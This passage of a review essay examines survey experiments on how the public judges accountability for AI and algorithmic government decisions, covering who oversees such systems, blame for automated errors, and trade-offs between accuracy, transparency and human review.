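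Wang and colleagues could best fix this by publishing the results for everyone who rated the vignettes, including those who failed the check. Researchers who repeat the experiment can avoid the problem by putting the check before the first vignette. Such exclusions are common. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental articles that three leading political science journals published from 2012 to 2014, and found that about one in four dropped or separated respondents by criteria that the treatment might have affected.

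### Three ratings from each person

Repeated ratings make the estimates more precise, but they can also create a carryover effect, in which what people read earlier affects their later ratings. For example, someone who has just read about oversight by experts may judge oversight by citizens differently from someone who starts with citizens.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, analyse the simplest case, in which everyone rates two versions and chance decides the order. Applied to citizens and experts, their reasoning goes as follows. The first ratings are untouched by carryover, so comparing them gives the true gap, τ. The second ratings give τ + δ. Here δ is the average shift in second ratings among people who read about experts first, minus the average shift among people who read about citizens first. Averaging the two comparisons gives:

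estimated gap = τ + δ/2

Carryover does not bias the estimate if it is the same in both orders. If everybody adds 0.1 points to whatever they read second, δ is zero and the shifts cancel. But suppose the contrast with experts makes citizens look 0.1 points better, and the contrast with citizens makes experts look 0.1 points worse. Then δ is 0.2, and the estimate overstates the citizens' lead by 0.1 points.

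The formula for the Chinese experiment would be more complicated, because it has three ratings drawn from nine versions, but the two-version case gives a sense of scale. If nobody really preferred citizens to experts, δ would have to be about 0.37 points to produce the 0.183-point lead. That would be a large effect for the order in which people read a few short texts. The citizens' lead over leaders is easier to explain this way, since a δ of about 0.23 could account for all of it.

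Analysing only the first vignette that each person rated removes carryover completely, but it leaves about 326 ratings for each account holder. If the true gap between citizens and experts is 0.183 points, a comparison with so few ratings would reach statistical significance only about 40 per cent of the time.

Another safeguard is to test for carryover and ignore it if the test finds nothing, but Liu and Zhang show that the test can miss it. They took data from an experiment in which 453 people rated government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", and subtracted 0.20 points from the second answers of everyone who read the versions in one order. The standard test did not detect the change. They recommend that researchers explain why carryover should be similar in every order and report how large a difference would overturn their conclusion. Many of the published findings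 they checked this way held up.

Repeated ratings can also make an effect look too small, partly because people may try to keep their answers consistent. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six well-known political science experiments on three samples of American adults, totalling 13,163 people. They randomly assigned respondents to answer the key question once or twice. In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the effect was smaller among people who answered twice. When the same people rated both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", for example, the gap between the two ratings shrank by 20 to 33 per cent. In one exception, the effect of a drug clinic's distance from home grew by 77 per cent. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions for most purposes because the gain in precision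 usually outweighs the bias.

If something similar happened in China, the real preference for citizens over experts would be larger than 0.183 points. In experiments where people rated two versions of the same thing, Jordan and colleagues found shrinkage of at most 43 per cent. Correcting for that much would raise the lead to about 0.32 points, or a d of about 0.24, which researchers would still call small.

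### A young sample and a decision without a mistake

The respondents were young, and Wang and colleagues had screened them for knowledge of AI. The screening was reasonable, since people who do not know what an AI system is can hardly judge who should answer for one. But many of the people who depend on welfare offices are old, and many know little about AI, so this sample cannot show how they would rate experts. They might rate experts higher because they would not trust themselves or their neighbours to question a technical answer, or lower because they see experts as another group of strangers whose explanations they cannot follow.

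This also limits how well the result tests participatory theory, which predicts that citizens' lead will be largest among people who depend on the decision. Respondents imagined being affected by a welfare decision, which is different from relying on one to pay the rent. A better test would compare current claimants with people who have never claimed welfare.

The experiment used a single scenario, a welfare decision. People may want citizens to oversee decisions about benefits, because claimants know their own circumstances, but prefer experts to oversee bridge inspections or the licensing of medicines. They may also think differently about decisions that affect others, such as which restaurants a city inspects. To find out, researchers would need to vary the decision as well as the account holder.

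Perhaps the most important limit is that the scenario contained no mistake. Accountability matters most when something has gone wrong, but respondents read about no underpaid claimant, no faulty employment data and no dubious excuse. They were judging whether an arrangement sounded right in advance. They never saw an expert show the value of expertise by finding out why an office had underpaid thousands of people, or a citizens' panel miss such a fault. The ranking might be the same when something has gone wrong, but this experiment did not test that.

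### Whether the effects are a lower bound

Wang and colleagues suggest that their estimates are a lower bound, which would mean that account holders matter more in real life than they did in the survey. This is plausible because a few words in a short text are a weak substitute for a real hearing, and people with money at stake may care more about who is asking the questions. The work of Jordan and colleagues suggests that repeated ratings may also have shrunk the gaps.

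But other features of the experiment would tend to exaggerate the gaps. Removing inattentive people probably made them larger than they would be among everyone recruited. The vignette also told respondents who the account holder was, while most claimants never learn who oversees the office that pays them, so the arrangement cannot raise their trust. In real life, the amount of the payment and the length of the wait would also compete for claimants' attention.

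The estimates are also statistically uncertain. With a rough standard error of 0.06, the data are compatible with a citizens' lead over experts of about 0.06 to 0.30 points. The estimate of 0.183 points could be a lower bound only if the real effect ran in the same direction, and nobody has established that for older people, for other kinds of decision or for cases where the office made a mistake. It is safer to read it as an estimate for attentive young people who know about AI and have no complaint about the decision.

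## Experiments on answering to citizens, to politicians and after a bad outcome

Respondents in China put citizens only narrowly ahead of political leaders, and nothing had gone wrong in the decision they read about. Another experiment compares citizens with politicians in a democracy, and several others examine how people react when a decision leaves them worse off or turns out to be wrong. None compares leaders, citizens and experts after an AI system has made an error.

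### Citizens and politicians in the Netherlands

Brummel and de Blok ran a preregistered vignette experiment with a representative sample of 1,574 people in the Netherlands. Accountability to citizens raised the perceived legitimacy of a public body, but accountability to politicians did not.

The Dutch experiment did not involve AI, and none of its respondents read about accountability to experts. It therefore supports only the Chinese finding that citizens rank above political leaders, though that was the part of the Chinese result in greater doubt. It also makes it less likely that respondents in China rated leaders below citizens only because they cannot vote those leaders out. If that were the reason, Dutch respondents, who can vote politicians out, should have viewed accountability to politicians more favourably.

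The Dutch experiment also tested whether having an account holder is better than having none. Wang and colleagues could only rank their three account holders, because all nine of their versions included one. The Dutch finding that political accountability has no effect requires a comparison with a body that lacks it. In the Netherlands, then, answering to citizens seems to add legitimacy that a public body would not otherwise have.

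However, a statistically significant effect and a non-significant one may still be close in size. Suppose Brummel and de Blok divided their respondents equally among no accountability, accountability to citizens and accountability to politicians, in groups of about 525. If the true effects were 0.2 standard deviations for citizens and 0.1 for politicians, such an experiment would detect the first about 90 per cent of the time and the second only about 37 per cent. The study could therefore easily have missed a small benefit from accountability to politicians. It is safer to conclude that answering to citizens helped than that answering to politicians had no effect.

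Officials may rank their account holders differently from how the public would. Accountable Governance, a website that collects behavioural research on public accountability, summarises a conjoint experiment by Marija Aleksovska, Thomas Schillemans and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen with public-sector decision-makers in the UK and the Netherlands. When several account holders had a legitimate claim, the consequences officials anticipated had the strongest effect on whose demands they put first. A residents' panel without powers could therefore make claimants trust the welfare office more while the office still put the council first.

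Adding a panel also adds to the demands on the welfare office. In an experiment with 270 Dutch regulators, Aleksovska and Schillemans found that the number of account holders affected how likely the regulators were to seek help or procrastinate, and that conflict between the account holders' demands had a stronger effect. A panel may therefore cause the office little trouble if it wants the same thing as the council, but may slow the office down if it wants fewer underpayments while the council wants lower spending.

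### People who lose by a decision

Accountability is likely to matter more to people whom a decision has hurt. Someone who receives a smaller subsidy than she hoped for has more reason to ask whether the amount is right, who could change it and who supervises the office than someone who receives what she hoped for.

The Dutch evidence that accountability matters more after a bad outcome is weak. Brummel and de Blok found very similar patterns among people who gained from the decision and people who lost from it. Accountability was slightly more important to the losers. But an experiment of this size can miss quite large differences between groups. If the researchers crossed three accountability conditions with two outcomes, each of the six combinations had about 262 people. The effect of accountability would then have to differ by roughly 0.24 standard deviations between winners and losers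 to be statistically significant, which is more than the whole effect in many vignette experiments.

*Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* (2026) reports three survey experiments on AI in public decision-making, with 1,135 participants in China. Accountability mattered most for legitimacy when an AI decision brought people losses, while the system's effectiveness mattered more when the outcome was good for them. How the two worked together also depended on the outcome, so an office cannot assume that an accurate system makes up for weak oversight equally well in every case.

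The two studies are compatible, since one concerns public bodies in general and the other concerns AI. People may feel a stronger need for someone to question a system when they cannot argue with it themselves. If the Chinese finding is right, a welfare office that surveys only satisfied claimants will conclude that claimants care about speed and accuracy, and will learn little about what underpaid claimants want.

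The finding also bears on the comparison of leaders, citizens and experts, but less directly. If the respondents of Wang and colleagues had read about a loss, accountability in general might have mattered more to them, but the citizens' lead would not necessarily have grown, because a loss could make every account holder more valuable by the same amount. The gaps between them would change only if a loss made people want something that one account holder offers more than the others do, such as a politician's power to order back payments or an expert's ability to find the fault.

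A loss is also different from an error. The claimant who should have received €450 lost money because the system was wrong, but another claimant might receive €300 because that is what the rules allow. Both have reason to want an explanation, but only the first needs a correction. An account holder who gives both a sympathetic hearing has done little for the first claimant until her payment is corrected.

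### What happens after the decision

Public bodies often try to win acceptance for an unpopular decision by consulting people beforehand. In *It's Not Over When It's Over?* (2022), de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson turned to what happens afterwards. They identified four things that could make a decision more legitimate once it is official:

- how the decision-makers announce it
- how they explain it in public
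- whether people can have their say about it after the fact
- whether the decision-makers do something to reduce the harm

They tested the idea in two survey experiments on school closures, with large samples of Swedish adults. The results suggest that procedures after a decision can increase its legitimacy, and that this effect does not depend on the process that came before the decision. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (2023), a Swedish-language account of the work, presents school closures as an example of local decisions that affect people's everyday lives and that governments must sometimes make against the interests of large groups.

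Their explanation is that a formal decision prompts the people it affects to reconsider what they believe about it. A parent might ignore two years of planning meetings and form her first firm opinion on the day the closure becomes official. This applies even more strongly to automated decisions about individuals, because hardly any claimant follows a city's purchase of welfare software. The letter that sets her subsidy may be the first she hears of it, and the procedure that follows is likely to be the only one she sees.

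Three of the four measures (the explanation, the chance to speak and the action to reduce the harm) resemble parts of accountability. Yet a welfare office could write a clearer letter, open a complaints line and offer temporary help with the rent without any outside council, panel or expert committee judging its conduct. So when an experiment finds that accountability raises legitimacy, this may be partly because respondents expect better treatment afterwards, whoever the account holder is.

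Parents and councillors can disagree about a school closure indefinitely because it is a choice between competing interests. But the decision about the claimant's subsidy has a right answer, and a chance to speak helps her mainly if it leads someone to look at her employment record.

### When people cannot challenge the system

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examined the opposite situation, in which people learn that they may have no effective way to challenge an AI decision. They apply principal-agent theory, with the public as the principal and the AI system as the agent. Each of 1,201 people in the UK read one description of tax administration, one of welfare and one of bail decisions. For each topic, chance determined which of five versions they read. One described human officials and another described AI and its benefits. The remaining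 three added a warning to the benefits:

- the government might become unable to manage without the system (dependency)
- outsiders might be unable to see how it reaches decisions (assessability)
- people might be unable to challenge its decisions (contestability)

The contestability warning stressed how hard it is to hold AI accountable, especially when it makes a mistake. It raised people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions from an average of 4.14 for human officials to 5.36 on a 7-point scale, a large difference (0.84 standard deviations).

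Some of that increase came from the mere use of AI, since the version that mentioned only benefits already raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points, to about 4.50. The warning accounts for the remaining 0.86 points, or about 70 per cent of the total. Trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 when people read only about the benefits, but fell below the level for human officials when they also read any of the warnings. Among respondents who read a warning, about two-thirds or more wanted the state to use less AI.

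A preliminary test with 301 people indicates that readers understood the point about recourse. Those who read the contestability warning agreed 0.9 points less than those who read about human officials that they could effectively challenge a state decision if they had been treated unfairly. The main experiment also avoids a weakness of the Chinese one, because Wuttke and colleagues placed their attention checks before the vignettes and excluded only three people for failing them.

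People plausibly care more about whether anyone can challenge a system than about who does it, but the roughly sixfold difference between the British effect of 0.84 standard deviations and the citizens' lead of 0.134 over experts in China is not a good measure of how much more. The British figure measures a sense of control and the Chinese one measures trust. A full paragraph of warning is also a much stronger stimulus than a change in who is named as holding the system to account.

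Another reason for caution is that the warnings about dependency and assessability both produced an average of 5.43, almost the same as the warning about contestability. People may dislike all three risks about equally, or any paragraph of bad news about government AI might have had the same effect. Wuttke and colleagues also did not test a version in which people could easily challenge the system. Their results show that learning about missing recourse does damage, but adding a citizens' panel or an appeal might repair only part of it.

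Publishing information about the system is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for accountability. *Is Algorithmic Accessibility Sufficient?* (Li and Sun, 2025) reports two survey experiments that varied an algorithm's accountability and its accessibility, broadly whether outsiders can get at it. Accountability had the stronger influence on whether people considered the algorithm, and the bureaucrats who worked with it, trustworthy. This fits Busuioc's distinction between transparency and accountability. Li and Sun also varied the risk of the decision, and the effect of accountability on trust in the algorithm depended on that risk.

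### Blame when AI makes the error

Those who hold automated decisions to account are more likely to act when the public is angry, so it matters whom people blame for an automated error. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had caused the error or assisted with the decision than when a human had decided alone. They blamed the authorities more when they had information about how deserving the victims were.

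The same €150 underpayment would then damage the welfare office's reputation less if software had a part in it, and politicians looking for scandals would have less reason to investigate. The finding about victims suggests a partial remedy, since a claimant who can tell the public about her circumstances may attract attention that an error rate does not. But this helps sympathetic victims most, and a system can be equally wrong about people the public has little sympathy for.

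Automation does not always protect a public body in this way. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, ran a pre-registered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by humans. They held an organisation more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had.

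The two results conflict only in part, because Tao and colleagues studied blame for administrative errors in China, while Alon-Barkat and colleagues studied responsibility for discrimination in the Netherlands. People may see discrimination as too serious for the use of a tool to excuse, but see a wrong amount on a letter as a normal computer error. They may also think an office is responsible for an error without wanting to blame it much. The difference may instead come from the countries. An experiment that described both an ordinary error and a discriminatory one to people in both countries could separate these explanations.

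The Dutch finding about outside developers is more worrying for accountability, because governments buy so much of their software. A city that commissions a subsidy system still chooses the supplier, writes the contract and decides whether to test the product. If residents hold the city less responsible than they would for a system of its own, it can avoid some blame by buying software. An account holder who is guided by public anger may then press the city too lightly, and may have no authority over the supplier.

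Officials may also behave differently depending on how much blame they expect. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy report that ethicists worry decision-makers will rely too heavily on algorithms, partly because they fear punishment for departing from the recommendation. The official who confirmed €300 in a few seconds had little to gain from overruling the system, and she alone would have been responsible if she had raised the amount and been wrong.

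### Whether people look first to officials or to politicians

*Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes* (Albrecht, Korac and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment on a simpler public service, street cleaning, with no AI involved. In 2018, 2,277 people read about an imaginary city of about 20,000 inhabitants. About half read that residents' satisfaction with street cleaning had fallen from 95 to 80 per cent in a year, and the rest read that it had risen from 80 to 95 per cent. Everyone then rated how responsible the mayor and the city's service unit were, and whether they should face sanctions or receive a reward.

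| Average rating on a 7-point scale | Service unit | Mayor | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the fall in satisfaction | 4.73 | 4.19 | 0.39 |
| Responsible for the rise in satisfaction | 4.75 | 4.33 | 0.32 |
| Should answer for the fall | 4.79 | 4.31 | 0.42 |
| Should receive a reward for the rise | 4.10 | 3.51 | 0.50 |

People held the administration most responsible in every comparison. The gap between the administration and the mayor was slightly wider when satisfaction fell, because people held the mayor a little more responsible for improvement than for decline. Albrecht and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar order, in which respondents held the agency that did the work most responsible, followed by the ministry and then the minister.

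These ratings are about who should give an account. They match the preference in China for hearing from the official who used the AI system, and they suggest that people want an explanation from whoever was closest to the work. But the average respondent also leaned towards making the mayor answer for the decline, so the ratings do not show that people want politicians to stay out of it.

Respondents also did not treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide between the mayor and the service unit. Among those who read about the decline, each extra point of responsibility assigned to the mayor went with about 0.60 more points of support for making the mayor answer for it. Each extra point assigned to the service unit also went with 0.15 more points of support for making the mayor answer. Some of this may reflect people who agree with every statement in a survey. But the results give no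 sign that mayors avoid having to answer when the public finds fault with their staff.

This helps to explain why accountability to politicians might do little for legitimacy in the Netherlands. A politician who questions an office is supposed to judge it from outside, but many people see her as partly responsible for what it does. Residents on a panel and independent experts do not have that problem. This explanation is still a guess, because Albrecht and colleagues did not ask who should do the questioning, and because it is relatively easy to tell who did what in street cleaning. Residents who see a dirty street know that somebody failed to sweep it, but a claimant who gets the wrong subsidy cannot see which of the many people involved made the mistake, and may know only the mayor's name.

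## How much oversight counts beside accuracy and human review

The Chinese experiment varied who gave an account and who received it, but not how often the system was right. A claimant wants someone to answer for the €300, but she would rather the system had calculated €450 in the first place. Conjoint experiments can measure how much weight people give to accuracy, human review and oversight.

### What Germans would give up for better predictions

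*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two conjoint studies in Germany with more than 3,000 participants aged 18 to 74. The article gives no fieldwork dates, but the studies must have taken place before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. The first study covered a police system that predicts where burglaries will happen over the next five days, and the second added a system that predicts who will develop skin cancer.

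Each respondent made ten choices, each time between two versions of a system and no system at all. The versions differed in four ways:

- effectiveness, meaning how many of every 100 burglaries or cancers the system predicts (its true positive rate)
- transparency, with three levels: only the software company knows how the system works, the organisation using it also understands the general logic, or independent experts test it thoroughly
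- whether the designers ignore stakeholders, ask for their opinions or ask for their consent
- an annual cost of €6, €12 or €18 per household

Transparency and stakeholder involvement both made a system more attractive, but effectiveness had the strongest influence. In the first study, each extra percentage point of effectiveness added about 0.15 to a system's "utility", the statistical model's score for how attractive it is. Letting the police understand the system added about 0.675, as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of effectiveness.

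The model converts a difference in utility into a prediction about what people will choose:

share choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of A − utility of B))

Suppose two systems, A and B, cost the same and involve stakeholders equally. Only the vendor understands system A, while the police understand system B, which predicts 5 of every 100 burglaries.

| Burglaries that A predicts, per 100 | Utility of A minus utility of B | Share choosing A over B |
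|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.675 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.75 − 0.675 = 0.075 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.5 − 0.675 = 0.825 | 70% |

If the two systems perform equally well, about two-thirds of people prefer the one the police understand to the secret one. If the secret system predicts twice as many burglaries as the other, people split almost evenly, and if it predicts three times as many, most choose it.

König and colleagues conclude that people will give up transparency and stakeholder involvement for small gains in effectiveness, and so seem unlikely to demand accountable algorithms. But the gains are small only in percentage points. Going from 5 to 9.5 predicted burglaries per 100 nearly doubles the number predicted. Respondents who saw true positive rates between 85 and 95 per cent valued transparency as much as a gain of slightly more than 6 points. For skin cancer, a rise from 85 to 91 per cent would cut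 missed cases from 15 to 9 per 100. A patient could reasonably prefer that improvement to knowing that the hospital understands its software.

The ranking of features also depends on the range of values that respondents saw. König and colleagues report that real systems for predicting burglaries have true positive rates of 5 to 10 per cent, and they added 15 per cent as a hypothetical improvement. Over the real range, effectiveness is worth 0.75 and transparency about 0.675, so the two matter almost equally. Effectiveness matters much more than transparency only when the 15 per cent level is included.

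Respondents did not seem to have a fixed idea of how effective a system ought to be. Those who saw rates of 5 to 15 per cent were no more likely to reject the systems than those who saw 85 to 95 per cent. Some participants in the first study were also told that a human expert predicts only 2.1 per cent of burglaries, but this made no difference to their choices. People apparently compared the numbers they were shown, which gives a government considerable freedom to make a system look effective.

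The most important result for choosing an account holder is that respondents valued thorough testing by independent experts no more than the police's own general understanding of the system. If people wanted expert oversight because only experts can question a technical answer, they should have valued the testing more. One possible reason they didn't is that König and colleagues give government experts as an example of independent experts, and respondents who pictured such people may not have seen them as very independent of the police. Respondents also valued asking stakeholders for consent no more than asking for their opinions, although only consent lets stakeholders refuse. Both happen before the system makes any decisions, so Bovens would call them participation.

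### When respondents also see the mistakes

The true positive rate does not count false alarms. A police system can predict more burglaries by flagging more streets, but this also sends officers to places where nothing happens and puts more innocent people under surveillance. König and colleagues warned respondents about hidden bias but did not tell them how many false alarms each system produced.

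*Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports a study in which about 9,000 respondents chose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic. The decision-makers decided whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve bank loans. Respondents saw the rate of crime or loan default that resulted from each one's decisions, and its false positive rates for white people and for minorities. A false positive is a person whom the decision-maker wrongly treats as a risk. Respondents gave the most weight to efficiency, meaning low crime or few defaults, and the least to fairness, meaning a small gap between the two false positive rates.

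In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit to how much accuracy people will give up for fairness. They compared algorithms that ignore group membership with less accurate ones that reduce the gaps in outcomes between groups. Support for the second kind fell sharply as they became less accurate. Whoever holds a welfare office to account and persuades it to treat groups more equally may therefore lose public support if the office makes more mistakes as a result.

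These experiments support the German finding that results weigh heavily, but neither let respondents choose who should hold the system to account. Like the German studies, they also assume that respondents can believe the performance figures. That assumption matters a great deal for accountability because, in practice, someone has to check those figures. A respondent who chooses a secret system with a high true positive rate is relying on a number that secrecy would normally make doubtful.

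Oversight can also improve accuracy. If an account holder discovers that the office counts wages from old jobs, and the office corrects the rule, later payments will be more accurate. A conjoint experiment leaves this benefit out because it varies accuracy and oversight independently. König and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-offs in their studies may not exist in practice. Their estimates measure how much people value transparency apart from its effect on results, which is probably less than they would value it overall.

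### A hearing, an appeal and a human reviewer

People may also care more about procedures they can use themselves than about inspections of the system that they never see. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 American adults to judge five proposals each. Every proposal was for using an algorithm in a government programme, and the proposals varied on nine features, including accuracy, explanations, stakeholder engagement, oversight and human involvement. Respondents said whether each proposal was acceptable, fair and efficient.

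Four features stood out for acceptability:

- an explanation of the decision
- notice to the person affected
- the option of a hearing
- a human in the decision-making process

All four concern how the agency treats an individual, not whether a politician, a citizens' panel or an expert committee should hold it to account. Haim and Yogev had predicted that stakeholder engagement and oversight mechanisms would also help, but they don't list either among the components key to public support. Oversight may still have had some effect, but people seem most interested in what happens to their own case.

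Accuracy mattered most when respondents judged efficiency, while the policy area mattered most when they judged fairness and acceptability. This helps to reconcile the American result with the German one. König and colleagues asked people which system they would choose, which combines everything they care about into one answer, while Haim and Yogev asked about each judgment separately. A claimant could prefer the more accurate of two subsidy systems and still find both unacceptable if neither lets her speak to anyone about a mistake.

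*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that being able to challenge decisions matters. Among UK residents asked about systems for processing immigration visas and parking permits, an appeals system increased both acceptance and perceived fairness. So did high accuracy, greater transparency, lower cost, keeping the data private and leaving private companies out. The fieldwork probably took place before June 2021, when the journal received the article.

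A 2018 draft of *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, reported that several issues that concern scholars matter little to the public. People trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even when they knew almost nothing about the algorithm. That may still be true of forecasts of elections or reoffending, which the draft studied. But when a system decides whether someone gets a permit or a benefit, the later experiments show that people want some of the safeguards scholars recommend, particularly those they could use themselves.

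Horvath and colleagues found that more human involvement tended to raise acceptance but had less influence on perceived fairness. Respondents wanted more of it for visas, and for parking permits when administrators had little discretion. When administrators had a lot of discretion over parking permits, respondents preferred to limit the human role. They may have worried that administrators would favour some drivers over others.

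Horvath and colleagues had also expected human involvement to compensate for a system's other faults, such as low accuracy or a high price, but they found little evidence that it did. A welfare office that has an official confirm each payment can therefore expect the public to find its system somewhat more acceptable, but not to overlook the system's errors.

In Finland, by contrast, human discretion increased perceived legitimacy. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports survey experiments on automated child protection decisions with 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Both groups considered decisions more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when humans had discretion. The results most likely differ from Britain's because the decisions were of a different type. Families differ in ways that a rule may miss, and taking a child away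 does far more harm than refusing a parking space. Housing subsidies fall in between, since a formula sets the amount but people's circumstances change faster than their records do.

The effects in Finland were larger among administrators than among citizens, though administrators did not necessarily end up with a higher opinion of the decisions, since their ratings may have started lower. The result suggests that officials who judge a safeguard by their own reaction will overestimate how much it reassures the public. Administrators also have a professional interest in discretion, because it keeps decisions in the hands of people like them.

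The importance of the decision may change how much weight people give to procedures. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Martin and Waldman (2022) criticise accountability research for concentrating on procedural tools while neglecting whether and when people see algorithmic policy decisions as legitimate. Their survey therefore varied the type of decision as well as its governance, the data used and the resulting errors. In discussing their own findings, König and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, which suggests that people stop putting performance first at the highest levels of politics, where they want strong accountability or no algorithm at all.

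### Governments, companies and who writes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between public and private authority over AI, which none of the experiments above did. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, came from government authorities or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

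A proposal from government authorities was 2.9 percentage points more likely to win than one from technology companies, while a focus on safety raised a proposal's chances by 12.5 points. Respondents therefore cared far more about the rules' purpose than about who wrote them. People in the German studies similarly cared more about a system's results than about who could examine it.

The preference for government was not universal. In the table, a negative number means that respondents favoured companies.

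| Country | Government's lead over companies, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| China | 10.5 | 9.0 to 11.9 |
| Germany | 5.7 | 4.2 to 7.2 |
| United Kingdom | 5.2 | 2.2 to 8.2 |
| United States | 2.8 | 1.3 to 4.3 |
| India | 1.6 | −1.5 to 4.7 |
| Brazil | −2.6 | −4.4 to −0.8 |
| South Africa | −3.0 | −6.5 to 0.6 |

Without China, government's average lead in the other six countries would be only about 1.6 points. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to private authority because publics tend to favour non-state alternatives where states are less able to govern complex technologies. The lead also varied by subject. Government led by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 points for warfare, but respondents had no clear preference about the workplace, where companies are the main users of AI.

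The preference also grew after the first of the three subjects that each respondent saw. Compared with the first subject, government's lead was 4.0 points larger for the second and 2.9 points larger for the third. If the average lead was 2.9 points, the lead for the first subject must have been only about 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. People may have formed a considered view as they compared more proposals, or their earlier answers may have influenced their later ones. Either way, someone who answered only once might have had almost no preference.

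Lundgren and Tallberg put a demanding attention check before the proposals. About 39 per cent of people failed it, compared with 31 per cent in China, but the main analysis kept everybody. Among those who passed, preferences were slightly stronger but otherwise much the same. This fits the suspicion that removing inattentive people from Wang and colleagues' experiment enlarged the citizens' lead rather than created it, although the two surveys asked about different things.

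People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly favoured government over companies more strongly than others did. Wang and colleagues screened respondents for knowledge of AI, so their sample may differ from the wider public in its views on oversight as well as in age.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should develop the rules, not who should judge how people have behaved under them. The preference for government therefore does not show a preference for political leaders as account holders. A parliament can write a law on automated benefits and leave an audit office, a court or a panel of claimants to question the officials who apply it.

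"Government authorities" is also a broad category. Respondents who chose government over technology companies might have pictured a minister, a regulator staffed by engineers or a residents' panel with legal powers, and the survey would record the same answer for all three. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government of any country, yet Chinese participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues rated citizens slightly above political leaders. These results are compatible because a person can trust both groups more than a company.

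Automated public decisions raise a further difficulty because the government itself usually uses the system. When a company uses AI to choose whom to hire, a government regulator judges it from outside. But when a city uses AI to set housing subsidies, preferring public to private authority doesn't settle whether the council, a residents' panel or independent experts should question the welfare office, or how far removed whoever does so should be from the politicians who bought the system.

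## Comparisons of expert bodies and citizens' panels in other decisions

There are few experiments in which people compare experts and lay people as overseers of a government's AI system. The most similar studies concern social media posts, food safety and citizens' panels on public policy. In the closest of these, on social media, participants ranked a panel of experts above a jury of ordinary users, the reverse of the Chinese ranking.

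### A panel of experts against a jury of users

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, compared four ways for Facebook to decide whether to remove a post: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a "digital jury" of users who deliberate on the post, and a panel of experts in fields such as law, human rights and journalism. They expected the jury to be seen as more legitimate than the experts because a jury represents the community. This prediction was wrong, as was Wang and colleagues' opposite prediction about citizens and experts in China.

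The 93 participants were American Facebook users recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each read four decisions, one by each process, in random order. The researchers had chosen nine real posts that people disagreed about, covering incitement to violence, hate speech and misinformation. They randomly assigned posts to processes and randomly varied whether each post stayed up. Participants then rated each process on five statements, for example that it can be trusted and that it should have authority over such decisions, and the ratings were added to give a score between 5 and 25.

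The expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury and 1.81 points higher than the algorithm. With a standard error of 0.61, the lead over the jury could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 2.9 points. The panel also scored about one point higher than the contractor, but chance could explain that gap and the gaps between the contractor, the algorithm and the jury.

At the end, participants picked out the most and the least trustworthy and impartial processes. Some named more than one.

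| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

About half considered the algorithm the most impartial, yet a third considered it the least trustworthy. A claimant might likewise accept that the subsidy calculator is impartial and still not trust its €300 figure.

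The participants' comments suggest why the jury did badly. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent thought the selection of jurors was not rigorous enough. A quarter praised the experts' training. Few participants cited independence from Facebook as a reason for considering the panel or the jury impartial, though Pan and colleagues had expected it to matter. Some participants criticised the expert panel too. One asked "what are the experts experts in?", and three of the seven who considered the panel the least impartial complained that it was unaccountable.

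### How much agreement with the outcome matters

Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered more than who had made it. Pan and colleagues measured agreement on a five-point scale, and each step towards agreement raised the score by 1.87 points. Moving from neutral to mild agreement raised it slightly more than replacing the jury with experts did, and moving from one end of the scale to the other changed it by about 7.4 points. Whether each post stayed up was random, so this pattern cannot simply mean that people agreed with the processes they already liked. The experts' lead was about the same whether or not people agreed with the decision, although a difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 93.

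Anyone who oversees a welfare office faces a similar difficulty. A claimant whose subsidy rises to €450 after a hearing will probably think better of whoever held it than one who learns that €300 is correct. So if a city tries a residents' panel in one district and an expert committee in another, it should compare people's views of the two among cases that ended the same way. Otherwise one body may look more legitimate only because it was more generous.

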